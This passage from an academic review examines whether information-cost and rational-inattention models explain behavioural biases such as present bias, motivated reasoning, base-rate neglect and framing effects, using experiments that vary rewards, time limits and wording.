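Noisy choice alone does not make people reverse their plans. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, a person chooses between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight on 15 April. If she discounts at a constant, modest rate, she always prefers the seven hours. In February, discounting makes the difference in value between the two jobs smaller, so under a Boltzmann rule she chooses less reliably than she would on 1 April. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) shows that such choices approach an even split as the outcomes move further into the future. A processing cost therefore makes her more likely to choose the seven hours on 1 April than in February, whereas present bias makes her put the work off on 1 April.

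The two accounts also differ over commitment. In February, a present-biased person who foresees the delay would accept up to an hour of extra work on some other future day to remove the 15 April option. A person with an information cost who can freely choose her information would give up nothing to remove it. She can ignore the option and do whatever she would have done without it, at the same information cost, so the extra option can't make her best result worse.

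A fixed default policy breaks this argument, because ignoring an option now takes effort. Consider a diner who values one dish at 10 and another at nothing, with λ at 5. If the menu lists only the good dish, she gets 10. If it lists both and her default gives each an equal chance, her payoff after processing costs is

λ·log[½·exp(10/λ) + ½·exp(0/λ)] = 7.17

She would pay up to 2.83 to have the bad dish removed from the menu. If she could adapt her default, she would set it to the good dish, keep her 10 and pay nothing.

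Fudenberg and Strzalecki study a family of models that includes the diner with the even default. They write the value of a menu of n options, in the notation used here, as

λ·log Σ exp(U(a)/λ) − k·λ·log n

where k measures aversion to choice. At k = 1 this is the diner's formula, and she wants to remove any option that is worse than average. At k = 0 it is the standard model in which tastes vary at random from one occasion to the next. The bad dish then raises the value of the menu to 10.63, because she might happen to fancy it. All these models give the same probabilities for a single choice from a given menu, so only her choices between menus can reveal k.

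Some demand for commitment thus comes from a wish for simplicity. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a reader who can subscribe to a magazine or decide on each issue separately. Suppose the price per copy is the same either way and she would skip three issues in ten if she decided separately. If k is above 0.51, she subscribes more often than not, even though the newsstand does not tempt her. A person with k = 1 who prefers menu A to menu B also ranks the combined menu between them, as theories of temptation predict. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that someone has a self-control problem just because she pays to remove an option.

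The size of the payment can help distinguish the explanations. With an even default, the diner would never pay more than λ·log 2, or 3.47, to remove the bad dish, however much she would lose by ordering it. A person with present bias would pay more as the harm from giving in grew. The timing of the decision distinguishes the explanations better. Fudenberg and Strzalecki's agent with k = 1 or more likes to postpone choosing, because that delays the cost of choosing. The present-biased worker who foresees her delay wants to decide in February.

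If b measures attention to the future, as Gabaix suggests, a person who pictured future costs more vividly would have a b closer to 1. This would explain why reminders or higher stakes helped. But the model assumes that she shrinks the future towards zero and leaves the present alone, and an explanation of present bias has to account for that difference.

Woodford's theory can also produce a bias towards the present, because a person with limited capacity does best to ignore attributes on which the options hardly differ. Suppose an evening on the sofa brings a person 10 units of comfort now but takes away one unit of health on each of 15 later days. She may notice the comfort and overlook all 15 losses, and so stay at home although going to the gym is better by 5 units. If she lost all 15 units on a single day, she would notice the loss and go. The bias favours concentrated effects whatever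 their date, so it can also favour the future, which no fixed b below 1 can produce. Woodford mentions people who choose a career with one large distant reward and overlook many small losses along the way.

### Wishes and the cost of changing one's mind

A student can win a prize s by saying correctly whether her exam mark was in the top half of the class. A low mark would also upset her, which lowers her payoff by k whichever answer she gives. In the low-mark state, Matějka and McKay's formula therefore has the factor exp(−k/λ) in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The factor cancels, so k does not affect her answers. Her beliefs after getting information about her mark must average to her prior, so they cannot lean towards the pleasant answer either.

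When two errors are not equally bad, people may favour actions that avoid the worse one. A doctor who would much rather order a needless scan than miss a tumour will order many scans, but she still knows that most of them will find nothing.

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, charge a person for moving her beliefs. Their model comes from variational inference, a method that statisticians use to approximate Bayes' rule by searching for the best available distribution. If p is her prior over states s, o is the evidence and q is the belief she ends up with, a simple version has her maximise

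Σ q(s)·u(s) + α·Σ q(s)·log P(o|s) − λ·D(q‖p)

The first term is the pleasure of holding the belief, the second rewards her for explaining the evidence, and the third is the cost of changing her mind. It resembles the Ortega–Braun formula, with beliefs in place of actions. For two states, good and bad, the solution is

log odds after = log odds before + (α/λ)·log[P(o|good)/P(o|bad)] + [u(good) − u(bad)]/λ

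where the odds are those of the good state. Suppose the student gives herself a 30 per cent chance of a high mark and then receives evidence that points neither way. If λ is 1 and believing in the high mark is worth one unit more to her, her belief rises to 54 per cent. If believing in the low mark is worth one unit more, it falls to 14. With no preference it stays at 30, whatever λ is. The wish determines the direction, and the cost determines how far she goes.

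Raising the information cost, λ, weakens the effect of a wish on belief. At λ = 10, the belief of the student who would like a high mark moves only from 30 to 32 per cent. In one of Hyland and Albarracin's simulations, two agents started with the same prior and saw the same evidence but had opposite wishes. Their final beliefs were far apart at low λ and converged as λ rose. In another simulation, an agent chose between pleasant evidence that would move it far from its prior and unpleasant evidence that would move it less. It chose the pleasant evidence at low λ and switched to the unpleasant evidence once λ passed a threshold.

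A cost of changing one's mind can explain stubbornness. When u is the same in both states and α/λ is one half, evidence that should multiply the odds by four only doubles them. But this applies to good and bad news alike, so a pessimist should resist encouragement as much as an optimist resists criticism. Hyland and Albarracin point out that a politician who breaks with the party faces a real penalty. But that penalty depends on which belief the politician adopts, so it belongs in u rather than D. They present the simulations as qualitative demonstrations and say the model still needs empirical testing.

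Gabaix sketches a similar fix for attention. People attend to a piece of news according to its usefulness, plus a bonus if the news is good, and a separate parameter sets the size of the bonus. Here too, the bias toward good news comes from the added term. Gabaix also notes that this self-serving bonus conflicts with loss aversion, another of the four biases, because loss-averse people seem to pay more attention to losses than to gains, and the bonus would make them pay more attention to gains.

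### Explaining a bias or relabelling it

Adding an assumption to an information-cost model only relabels a bias if the modeller chooses the assumption to match that bias. The assumption begins to explain the bias when researchers can determine it from other evidence and then use it to predict where the bias will grow, shrink or reverse.

Gabaix's survey recasts more than a dozen biases as inattention, but some of the defaults it uses only restate the bias. For overconfidence, the default is already a flattering view of oneself, perhaps that one drives as well as someone in the top tenth. For forecasting, a single default predicts both overreaction and underreaction, and which series will produce each. Suppose people assume that any series carries half of today's deviation into the next period, and adjust halfway towards the truth. They will treat a series with no persistence as if it had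 a persistence of 0.25, and so overreact to the latest change. They will treat a series with a true persistence of 0.9 as if it had 0.7, and so underreact. When the survey appeared, this idea had some indirect support but had not been tested directly.

A good fit to choice probabilities is weak evidence for a processing cost. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of unknown odds, can lead to the same formula as costly attention. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) concludes more broadly that, in strategic games, behaviour cannot distinguish rational inattention from a model in which players simply receive their information, unless the modeller assumes a highly structured setting or a special technology for acquiring information. Players may still be much worse off under rational inattention, because the cost of acquiring information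 can cancel out its whole value.

Specific assumptions make a theory easier to refute. Caplin and colleagues show that a version of Woodford's coding model with finitely many states and actions is a special case of their capacity model. Data that fail the No Improving Switches test would therefore refute that version of Woodford's model, even if the experimenter did not know how people encoded the outcomes. The framing repair becomes similarly testable if someone measures the two defaults in one set of problems and uses them to predict choices in another.

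To test for motivated reasoning, a researcher could toss a coin to decide which of two answers a person would profit from, and so know in advance which way her belief should lean. Hyland and Albarracin's formula would then predict how the lean varies with the size of the profit and the strength of the evidence. A person with no stake in either answer should show no lean, however costly she finds it to change her mind.

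## Experiments that raise the reward for being right

Information-cost models do best when the answer is visible and a person only has to look harder to find it. In the guessing task with 49 balls of one colour and 51 of the other, Dean and Neligh had 52 students make 50 guesses at each of four reward levels. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Because the points were chances of winning rather than cash, expected utility implies that 40 points were worth exactly eight times as much as 5, even to someone who dislikes risk.

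The students were right about 67 per cent of the time when the reward was 5 points, 71 per cent at 40, 72 per cent at 70 and 75 per cent at 95. Accuracy never fell as the reward rose, so the pooled choices pass NIAC, and they also pass NIAS. Individually, 81 per cent of the students showed no significant violation of either test. But both tests are easy to pass here, since blind guessing would pass them too.

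Adding an option is a more demanding test. In a separate experiment, Dean and Neligh gave 28 people versions of the bets in Matějka and McKay's example: a safe 50 points, a bet paying slightly more or somewhat less than that, and in some rounds a third bet paying 100 or nothing. When the second bet paid more than 50, people took it 28 per cent of the time without the third bet and 56 per cent of the time with it. A Boltzmann model rules out such an increase, and so does any model in which people see the balls with a fixed amount of noise. In the version paying 40 or 55 points, however, a Shannon cost with λ at 12 points predicts a rise from 0 to 99 per cent, while the seven people who faced that version went from 51 to 60 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

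People also used the prior sensibly. Another 54 participants learned that one colour had the majority in 50, 60, 75 or 85 per cent of rounds, and earned $10 for a right answer. As the prior rose from 50 to 85 per cent, the share of rounds in which they named the favoured colour when it was actually in the minority rose from 29 to 51 per cent. Only 11 per cent significantly failed NIAS at the most lopsided prior, and almost nobody did at the others. The Shannon model also implies that a person should stop looking once the prior exceeds the confidence she reached when the prior was 50 per cent. About 30 per cent of the people in that position always named the favoured colour, compared with at most 13 per cent of those who still had reason to look. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people kept looking when the model implies they should have stopped.

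### Shapes, dots and angles

In *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) showed online workers 24 polygons with seven to ten sides and asked whether there were more seven-sided or nine-sided ones. The difference was one, two, three or six shapes, depending on the worker. A right answer earned between 0 and 32 points towards a $10 prize, so the largest reward was worth $3.20. Of 814 workers, 402 spent at least five minutes on the 40 rounds, and the others did no better than chance at any reward level. Those 402 workers' choices passed every NIAS test and showed no significant violation of NIAC.

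This study also estimated the cost of attention. If a worker's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points once the reward reaches 20 points, the improvement must cost her about one point (5 per cent of 20), because she made it at that reward but not at lower ones. Adding up such steps gives the total cost. In the easiest version, 92 per cent accuracy cost about 8 cents a round, and in the hardest, 76 per cent accuracy cost about 11 cents. These costs correlated at 0.88 with median response times, which suggests that they measure something real. But in the easiest version the workers were also right more than 70 per cent of the time when a right answer earned nothing, whereas under a Shannon cost they would have guessed.

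Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, asked 81 people how many dots were on a screen. The number was always between 38 and 42. Each person saw one screen at every reward level from 1 to 100 points, with points counting towards a prize of $10 or $20. Seventy people passed both tests of consistency with rational inattention. Of these, 42 became detectably more accurate as the reward rose. The other 28 did not, and Dewan and Neligh call their consistency trivial.

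Fixed capacity is easier to refute, because in all these tasks the data pass the No Improving Switches test only if accuracy is the same at every reward. Caplin and colleagues, who devised the test, applied it to the existing data in March 2026. In the ball task, their first comparison, students playing for 5 points were right 67 per cent of the time, earning an average of 3.34 points per guess. For 40 points they were right 71 per cent of the time. With that better information they would have earned 3.55 points per guess in the 5-point problem, and under a capacity model they should have earned those extra 0.21 points. An information-cost model can explain why they didn't, because swapping the information used in the two problems would have lost them about 1.6 points in the 40-point problem.

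The same thing happened in all six comparisons between a lower and a higher reward, and the joint test rejects fixed capacity at the 1 per cent level. It does so for the shapes at every level of difficulty, and for the dots. Dewan and Neligh had also asked the same 81 people to judge whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. There the result was different, as the accuracy implied by the average earnings in the reanalysis makes plain:

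| Reward in points | Counting dots | Judging angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 48% | 45% |
| 26–50 | 54% | 44% |
| 51–75 | 64% | 46% |
| 76–100 | 71% | 44% |

Guessing would give 20 per cent in either task. People can recount the dots to be surer of their answer, but without a protractor they can only look at the angle for longer. The results for the shapes fit this explanation, since the workers with the hardest version responded least to the reward. In a further task, 55 people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. They were right 83 per cent of the time for 5 points and 84 per cent for 95, too small a difference to reject fixed capacity. But 5 points may already have been enough to make most of them check the equations.

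The reanalysis classifies the shape data as failing NIAC, although the original study found no significant violation. The reanalysis covers 32,560 choices, 40 for each of the 814 workers, so it appears to include those who rushed. Pooled accuracy fell from 69 per cent at 16 points to 68 per cent at 32, a drop that chance could easily explain.

### The Shannon cost and the size of the response

The ball data give a simple check on the Shannon cost, under which the odds of a right answer are exp(s/λ). At a reward of 5 points, accuracy was 67 per cent, which implies a λ of about 7 points. With that λ, accuracy at 40 points should be over 99 per cent, but it was 71 per cent. λ should be constant, but repeating the calculation at each reward gives values of about 7, 44, 74 and 85 points, a twelvefold rise.

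That calculation treats 52 people as one, which can mislead. Suppose every student follows the Shannon model exactly, but one in three has a λ so low that she is almost always right, even for 5 points, while the rest have a λ of 186 points. Their pooled accuracy at the four rewards would be 67, 70, 73 and 75 per cent, almost the same as in the experiment. The real students did vary this much. Some were close to 100 per cent at the lowest reward, and others hardly beat chance at the highest. The mismatch between the model and the pooled data is therefore only an illustration, not proof that individual students depart from the model.

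Comparing the same student's accuracy at two reward levels gives better evidence. In 221 such comparisons, Dean and Neligh found 66 in which accuracy rose significantly less than a Shannon cost predicts and 8 in which it rose significantly more. Twenty-one students departed from the prediction only by responding too little to the reward, and another 21 showed no significant departure. Some screens may have been harder than others, which would make accuracy rise less with the reward even within one student's data. Dean and Neligh expect this effect to be small because each screen showed 100 balls in random positions.

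A cost that climbs more steeply than the Shannon cost fits much better. For the pooled ball data, the best generalised entropy cost has a ρ of about 13, compared with 1 for the Shannon cost. When each student was fitted separately, one of the two more flexible costs was best for 42 per cent of students and the Shannon cost for 29 per cent. For the remaining 29 per cent, the best fit came from assuming that the student never looked. Even the flexible costs need a further adjustment when some states look more alike than others. When 23 people had to say which colour was in the majority and the split varied, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball the split moved away from 50, whereas a Shannon cost predicts no difference.

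The Shannon model did better in the dot-counting experiment, where it was the best fit for 19 of the 42 people who responded to the reward. A fixed cost, under which accuracy jumps from one level to another once the reward is large enough to justify the effort, fitted 10 people best, and two other smooth cost functions fitted the remaining 13. So researchers have good evidence that people work to be more accurate in counting tasks when the reward is higher, but much weaker evidence for any one cost function.

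### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

Errors of reasoning respond to rewards much less. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi on four well-known biases. Each student first answered two questions on one bias for no reward, then two on another bias for a prize randomly set at $1.30 or $130. Only one of the second two questions counted for payment. The larger prize was more than the median student's monthly income.

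The questions on base-rate neglect asked students to combine a general frequency with a piece of evidence. In one, 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, a mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and for 9.6 per cent of those who don't, and a woman tests positive. The probability that she has cancer is

0.01·0.80 / (0.01·0.80 + 0.99·0.096) = 7.8%

because healthy women are so numerous that they account for most of the positive results. Students also got a version of this kind of problem with a diagram and whole numbers, such as 8 positive tests among 10 women with cancer and 95 among 990 without.

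Contingent thinking means working out what would follow if something were the case. The experimenters tested it with a puzzle about four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown. A friend says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other, and the student must turn over only the cards that could prove the friend wrong. These are the 8 and the brown card, but many people choose the green one. A second version uses the same logic in a familiar setting. A bar must not serve alcohol to anyone under 18, and the cards show beer, soda, 16 years old and 25 years old.

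The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, one question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

To test anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, the experimenters used each student's phone number and year of birth to generate a number near 20 or near 80. They asked the student whether some quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate of the quantity.

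Students took about as long to answer for $1.30 as for nothing. For $130 they took 39 per cent longer, or 72 seconds per question. The table gives their accuracy for $1.30, the effect of raising the prize to $130, and the largest improvement within the 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Task | Right for $1.30 | Change for $130 (points) | Largest gain allowed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
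| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as whole numbers | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Anchoring did not weaken. Raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the ordinary prize and by 5.1 with the very large one. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter with the ordinary prize and by another quarter with the very large one.

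Earlier studies had mostly compared no payment with small payments. Camerer and Hogarth surveyed them in 1999 and concluded, as quoted by Enke and colleagues, that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". Incentives might still reduce an error without removing it, and the Nairobi results limit how large that reduction could be. The limit is only 3 or 4 percentage points for base rates given as percentages and for the cards with numbers and colours, while the results for the other three tasks are consistent with a moderate improvement.

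### A very high price or the wrong method

A defender of information costs can reply that the students found these problems extremely hard, and that $130 was not enough to make the necessary effort worthwhile. No flat response can refute this, because a steep enough cost will fit it. But the price it requires can be calculated. Take the Cognitive Reflection Test, the task where money helped most, and let the tempting answer be the default. Since only one of the two questions counted, the larger prize raised the average value of a right answer from $0.65 to $65. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 1.5. Under the Ortega–Braun rule,

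λ = ($65 − $0.65) / log 1.5 ≈ $160

This figure is rough because it again treats many people as one person, but it implies that a unit of information about the price of a ball costs more than most of these students earned in a month. When base rates were given as percentages, accuracy did not rise, so no finite cost of information fits the point estimate.

The students' use of time is also hard to explain by its cost. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. At the larger prize, that point was worth 65 cents on average, and the median student lived on about $4 a day. Yet they stopped after little more than a minute of extra work, although nobody nearly ran out of time. The correlation may overstate how much another minute would have helped, but if so, something other than a lack of time limited their accuracy.

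Enke and colleagues conclude that solving such problems depends less on effort than on finding the right way to look at them. A student who multiplies the wrong numbers won't fix the mistake by checking her multiplication, and she may not know that anything is wrong. Students rated their confidence at 6.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, for both the card puzzles and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the size of the prize hardly affected these ratings. Yet most of their answers were wrong, except in the drinking-age version of the card puzzle. Someone who is almost certain of a wrong answer sees little reason to gather more information, even when it is easy to get. An information-cost model can describe that person's decision to stop, but it doesn't explain the mistaken certainty.

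The card puzzles support this view. Replacing numbers and colours with drinks and ages, while keeping the logic the same, raised accuracy from 19 to 59 per cent at the smaller prize. Multiplying the prize by a hundred added at most 14 points to accuracy on either version. The model could explain the effect of the familiar setting by assuming that it makes information enormously easier to process, but it gives no reason why drinks and ages should make the same inference easier. The Cognitive Reflection Test fits too, because a student who pauses over her first answer can easily refute it. If the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 100, which is only 90 more.

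Base-rate neglect is the hardest bias to explain with an information cost, because the error goes in the wrong direction. A person who finds evidence hard to process should rely too much on the prior. In the mammogram problem she would answer close to the base rate of 1 per cent, but the students' answers were typically too high. Someone who ignores the base rate completely answers 80 per cent, and no Bayesian who accepted the figures in the question could believe that. About 10.3 per cent of all women test positive, so if 80 per cent of those women had cancer, at least 8.2 per cent of all women would have it, not 1 per cent.

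A larger prize did not reduce the average distance from the right answer. This counts against the defence of information-cost models that says the student has not taken in the figures and answers 80 per cent by default until she works out something better, because a larger prize should then move her answer towards the right one. Most participants in the ball experiment used a prior well enough to pass NIAS, so people are not generally unable to use one. Those participants had to weigh the prior against what they could see on a screen, whereas the students in Nairobi had to know which numbers to combine.

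Economists sometimes call errors of this kind mental gaps, to distinguish them from frictions such as the effort of searching or counting. In their study of shapes, Caplin and colleagues list several mental gaps that the theory they were testing does not cover. One example is a group of Indonesian seaweed farmers who never noticed that the size of the pods they planted affected their harvest, a mistake a farmer can make even while measuring everything else carefully.

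The Nairobi tasks do not test framing effects, loss aversion, present bias or motivated reasoning. Enke and colleagues chose problems with an objectively correct answer and deliberately left out biases that might reflect people's preferences. They point out that high stakes often change behaviour greatly in games and in choices that depend on preferences. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. With large sums, play moves closer to what economists predict for selfish, rational players. But someone who rejects a small offer may simply dislike being treated unfairly, so a change in her behaviour at higher stakes need not mean she has corrected a mistake.

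## Experiments on framing

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 lives are at risk. One group of people chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first programme, while the other offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group, 72 per cent chose the sure option, compared with 22 per cent in the second group. If a reward learner pooled two equal groups and ignored the wording, the sure option's share would be 47 per cent. The learner would infer that people hardly cared which programme they got, and its forecast would be off by 25 percentage points for either wording.

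Later experiments have confirmed the effect, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled more than 100 framing studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. An update twenty years later, summarised in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023), corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found an average of 0.52. In more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63 per cent of people took the sure option in the gain wording and 41 per cent in the loss wording, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. In *To save or lose?*, Im and Chen (2022) analysed the answers of 102,830 people in 49 countries to a version of the problem and found the effect in every country. Their average effect was 0.612 on a scale for comparing proportions,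 which corresponds to a gap of about 30 points if the two shares are equally far from 50 per cent.

### Less time to choose

If framing effects come from saving on thought, people should depend more on the wording when hurried. Diederich, Wyszynski and Ritov (2018), in *Moderators of framing effects in variations of the Asian Disease problem*, gave each of 43 students hundreds of short disease problems, with the options drawn as pie charts and either three seconds or one second to answer. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, ran a similar experiment with points that counted towards a cash bonus. A participant might start with 60 points and choose between a 30 per cent chance of keeping them all and a sure option, labelled either as keeping 18 points or as losing 42. The table shows how often people gambled.

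| Experiment | Time allowed | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diederich and colleagues | 3 seconds | 46% | 58% | 12 |
| Diederich and colleagues | 1 second | 36% | 66% | 30 |
| Roberts and colleagues | No limit | 52% | 64% | 12 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 1 second | 34% | 64% | 30 |

In the disease experiment, the one-second problems always came after the three-second ones, so tiredness or practice might have contributed. Roberts and colleagues alternated the two conditions and found almost the same gaps. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2017) had also found that time pressure strengthened framing effects in gambles.

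Roberts and colleagues tracked their participants' eyes to find out why time pressure strengthened the framing effect. With one second to choose, people looked first at the sure option in 68 per cent of gain problems but only 40 per cent of loss problems, probably because they could tell gains from losses by the colour of a pie chart in their peripheral vision. More than half the time they chose after a single look, usually taking the option they had looked at. An information-cost model would predict this if people have time for only one look and direct it where a reward seems likely. But the model explains why the framing effect grows under time pressure better than it explains why the effect exists at all. With unlimited time, the option people looked at first had no detectable effect on their choice, yet the wording still moved their choices by 12 points.

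When time limits are longer, extra time seems to strengthen framing effects instead of weakening them. Diederich and colleagues cite one experiment in which a 40-second deadline reduced framing effects, and another in which the effect was weaker with 35 seconds to answer than with 95. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the materials may explain the difference between fast and slow experiments, since the fast ones used pictures and the slow ones relied more on text. If so, time pressure changes which part of the problem people attend to, which can make the wording more or less influential. A processing cost that only kept people close to a default would not make the effect grow with more time.

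People who like to think carefully aren't reliably less susceptible to framing either. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, reanalysed the 43 students' choices and found a framing gap of 18 points among those with the lowest scores for analytic thinking and 23 points among those with middling scores. Kühberger concludes from the wider literature that thinking style has no consistent relationship with framing.

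### What people look up

In the disease problem, the wording apparently doesn't affect choices by changing what people look up. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger tracked which pieces of information people opened and found the same search under both wordings, even where the choices differed (as reported in Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*). This counts against any account in which the frame works by directing the search, although people may still interpret the same information differently.

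Chandramouli and Gernand's November 2026 study was mainly about language models but included 198 students at Penn State University. Each student read about an outbreak and a threatened reserve fund in gain wording, then a storm and a wildfire in loss wording. Before choosing between a safe option and a gamble in each scenario, students could open up to four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. When they had opened one card or none, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

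The framing effect seems to fade as people learn more, but the design cannot establish this. The students decided how many cards to open, the gain scenarios always came first, and no topic appeared in both gain and loss wordings. Students opened all four cards in 54 per cent of the gain decisions but 34 per cent of the loss decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired by the time they reached the loss scenarios. The cards mostly gave reasons to avoid the gamble, and some restated the outcomes in the opposite wording.

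The usual version of the Asian disease problem describes both outcomes of the gamble but only half of the sure option, such as the 200 people who are saved and not the 400 who are not. This imbalance may matter a good deal. Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappears when experimenters complete the sure option, and also when they leave out the gamble's two-thirds chance of saving nobody. If the effect arose because readers don't bother to subtract 200 from 600, the second change should not remove it, since it gives them more to work out. The imbalance therefore seems to matter more than the effort of filling in what is missing.

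### Larger outcomes and real money

Few framing experiments pay people according to their choices. Researchers can hardly take participants' own money, so they usually give them some to lose. A person might choose between winning $2 for certain and a one-third chance of winning $6, or might receive $6 and choose between losing $4 for certain and a two-thirds chance of losing all $6. In 2002 Kühberger and colleagues compared real with imaginary payoffs and small with medium-sized ones, and found the usual framing effect only with medium-sized payoffs. With small payoffs, people tended to gamble under either framing. Roberts and colleagues also paid participants according to their results, but a participant could earn at most five Canadian dollars from 320 choices, or less than two cents a choice.

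Other researchers have raised only hypothetical stakes. In a 2022 study described by Kühberger, DeKay and colleagues varied the size of the outcomes a hundredfold, along with the subject, the probabilities and much else. The framing gap averaged about 26 points and persisted across almost every variation. Diederich and colleagues found no reliable difference in the framing effect between problems involving 20 to 80 people and problems involving 2,000 to 8,000.

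These results show that the effect isn't confined to trivial scenarios, but they hardly test whether an information cost explains it, because nobody loses anything by answering a hypothetical question carelessly. Most of the problems also pair options with equal expected outcomes, so a default policy that changes with the wording would produce the same gap at any stakes. The Nairobi experiment raised real payoffs a hundredfold to study errors of reasoning, but none of these experiments does so while varying the wording of a choice between clearly unequal options.

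### Frames that change what people learn

Some frames clearly affect what people notice. Tversky and Kahneman offered 88 people two lotteries that paid according to the colour of a marble. One lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour, and all 88 people chose it. The researchers then offered 124 other people the same lotteries with some of the colours merged. A green marble now won $30 in the worse lottery and lost $10 in the better one, although the better one made up for this with other colours. This time, 58 per cent chose the worse lottery. The second group presumably wanted more money as much as the first did, but failed to see which lottery offered it.

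*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2014) distinguishes the effect of a list's layout from the effect of what people can infer from its order, such as how likely the first item is to be the best. Its experiments confirmed that the second effect exists. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) proposes a more general test. It assumes that a person's utility depends on what she gets and not on the wording, and that a frame changes only her information. An analyst who knows how often people take each action in each state looks for a single utility function that satisfies NIAS under both frames. If there is none, information alone cannot explain the difference in behavior between the frames. If there is at least one, the analyst can check whether the same frame leaves people better off under every utility function that satisfies NIAS.

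In one example, people choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one that offers better access to doctors half the time. With the usual description, they choose the cheap plan 80 per cent of the time when access is the same and 20 per cent of the time when the expensive plan has better access. A plain-language description raises these shares to 90 and 70 per cent. More people save money as a result, but their choices imply that they prefer the expensive plan when it has better access. The plain description therefore prevents 10 mistakes in every 100 choices when access is the same and causes 50 in every 100 when the expensive plan has better access. It could be better overall only if the first kind of mistake were more than five times as harmful as the second, and people's choices imply that it is at most three times as harmful.

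The original disease problem cannot be tested this way because neither programme saves more people on average. Suppose an experimenter varies the numbers so that the sure programme is better in 80 of 100 rounds, and pays a fixed prize for picking the better programme. Under the loss wording, a player gambles in 40 of those 80 rounds and in 18 of the other 20. 40 of her 58 gambles are mistakes, so she fails NIAS. If she knows how often each programme is better, the wording must have affected her choices in some way other than by changing what she learned. If she had gambled in only 10 of the 80 rounds, she would have passed, and the wording might merely have made the numbers harder or easier to compare.

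Caplin and Martin's model keeps the prior the same under both frames. It therefore leaves out frames that hint at which option is better, and some psychologists think such hints explain many framing effects.

### Whether a framing effect is an error

In decision theory, description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the rule depends on two assumptions: that the descriptions convey the same information, and that a rational person can rank all her options.

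The first assumption often fails because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. In a 2017 experiment by Leong and colleagues, people rated a basketball player as more valuable when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60% of shots". Readers of the first version also guessed that typical players scored less often. The experimenters then gave other people these guesses and a full description of the player, and the guesses alone reproduced the difference in ratings. The wording had much less effect on basketball experts, who presumably already knew what a typical player scores.

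This defence works well for labels such as "lean" and "fat" on mince, but less well for the disease problem. Both programmes in that problem are described in the same kind of wording, so the wording would have to hint at which programme is better. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown that it does. To show this, researchers would need to find that speakers talk about lives saved when the sure option is wiser and about deaths when the gamble is wiser. A simpler check would be to tell participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If they were responding to a hint, the framing effect should then disappear.

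Hints in the wording cannot explain every effect that resembles framing. Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Kühberger describes the result as comparable to human framing. The result also fits Woodford's proposal that the reference point follows expectations.

The second assumption fails if a person has no settled preference. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 may have no answer when asked whether she would rather have the hat or $15. If one description leads her to take the hat and another leads her to take the money, neither choice is wrong. This differs from exact indifference, where one extra dollar would be enough to make her take the money. An experimenter could test for the difference by having the sure programme save a few more people.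 If people were exactly indifferent before, they should now choose it under both wordings. If their preferences are incomplete, the framing effect should persist after small improvements and disappear after large ones.

A model with a processing cost and a default that depends on the wording predicts much the same pattern, so the experimenter would also have to vary how much time people have to think and how much they are rewarded for it. Careful thought should reduce the improvement needed to remove the effect if the cost model is right, but should make little difference if people have nothing further to discover about what they want.

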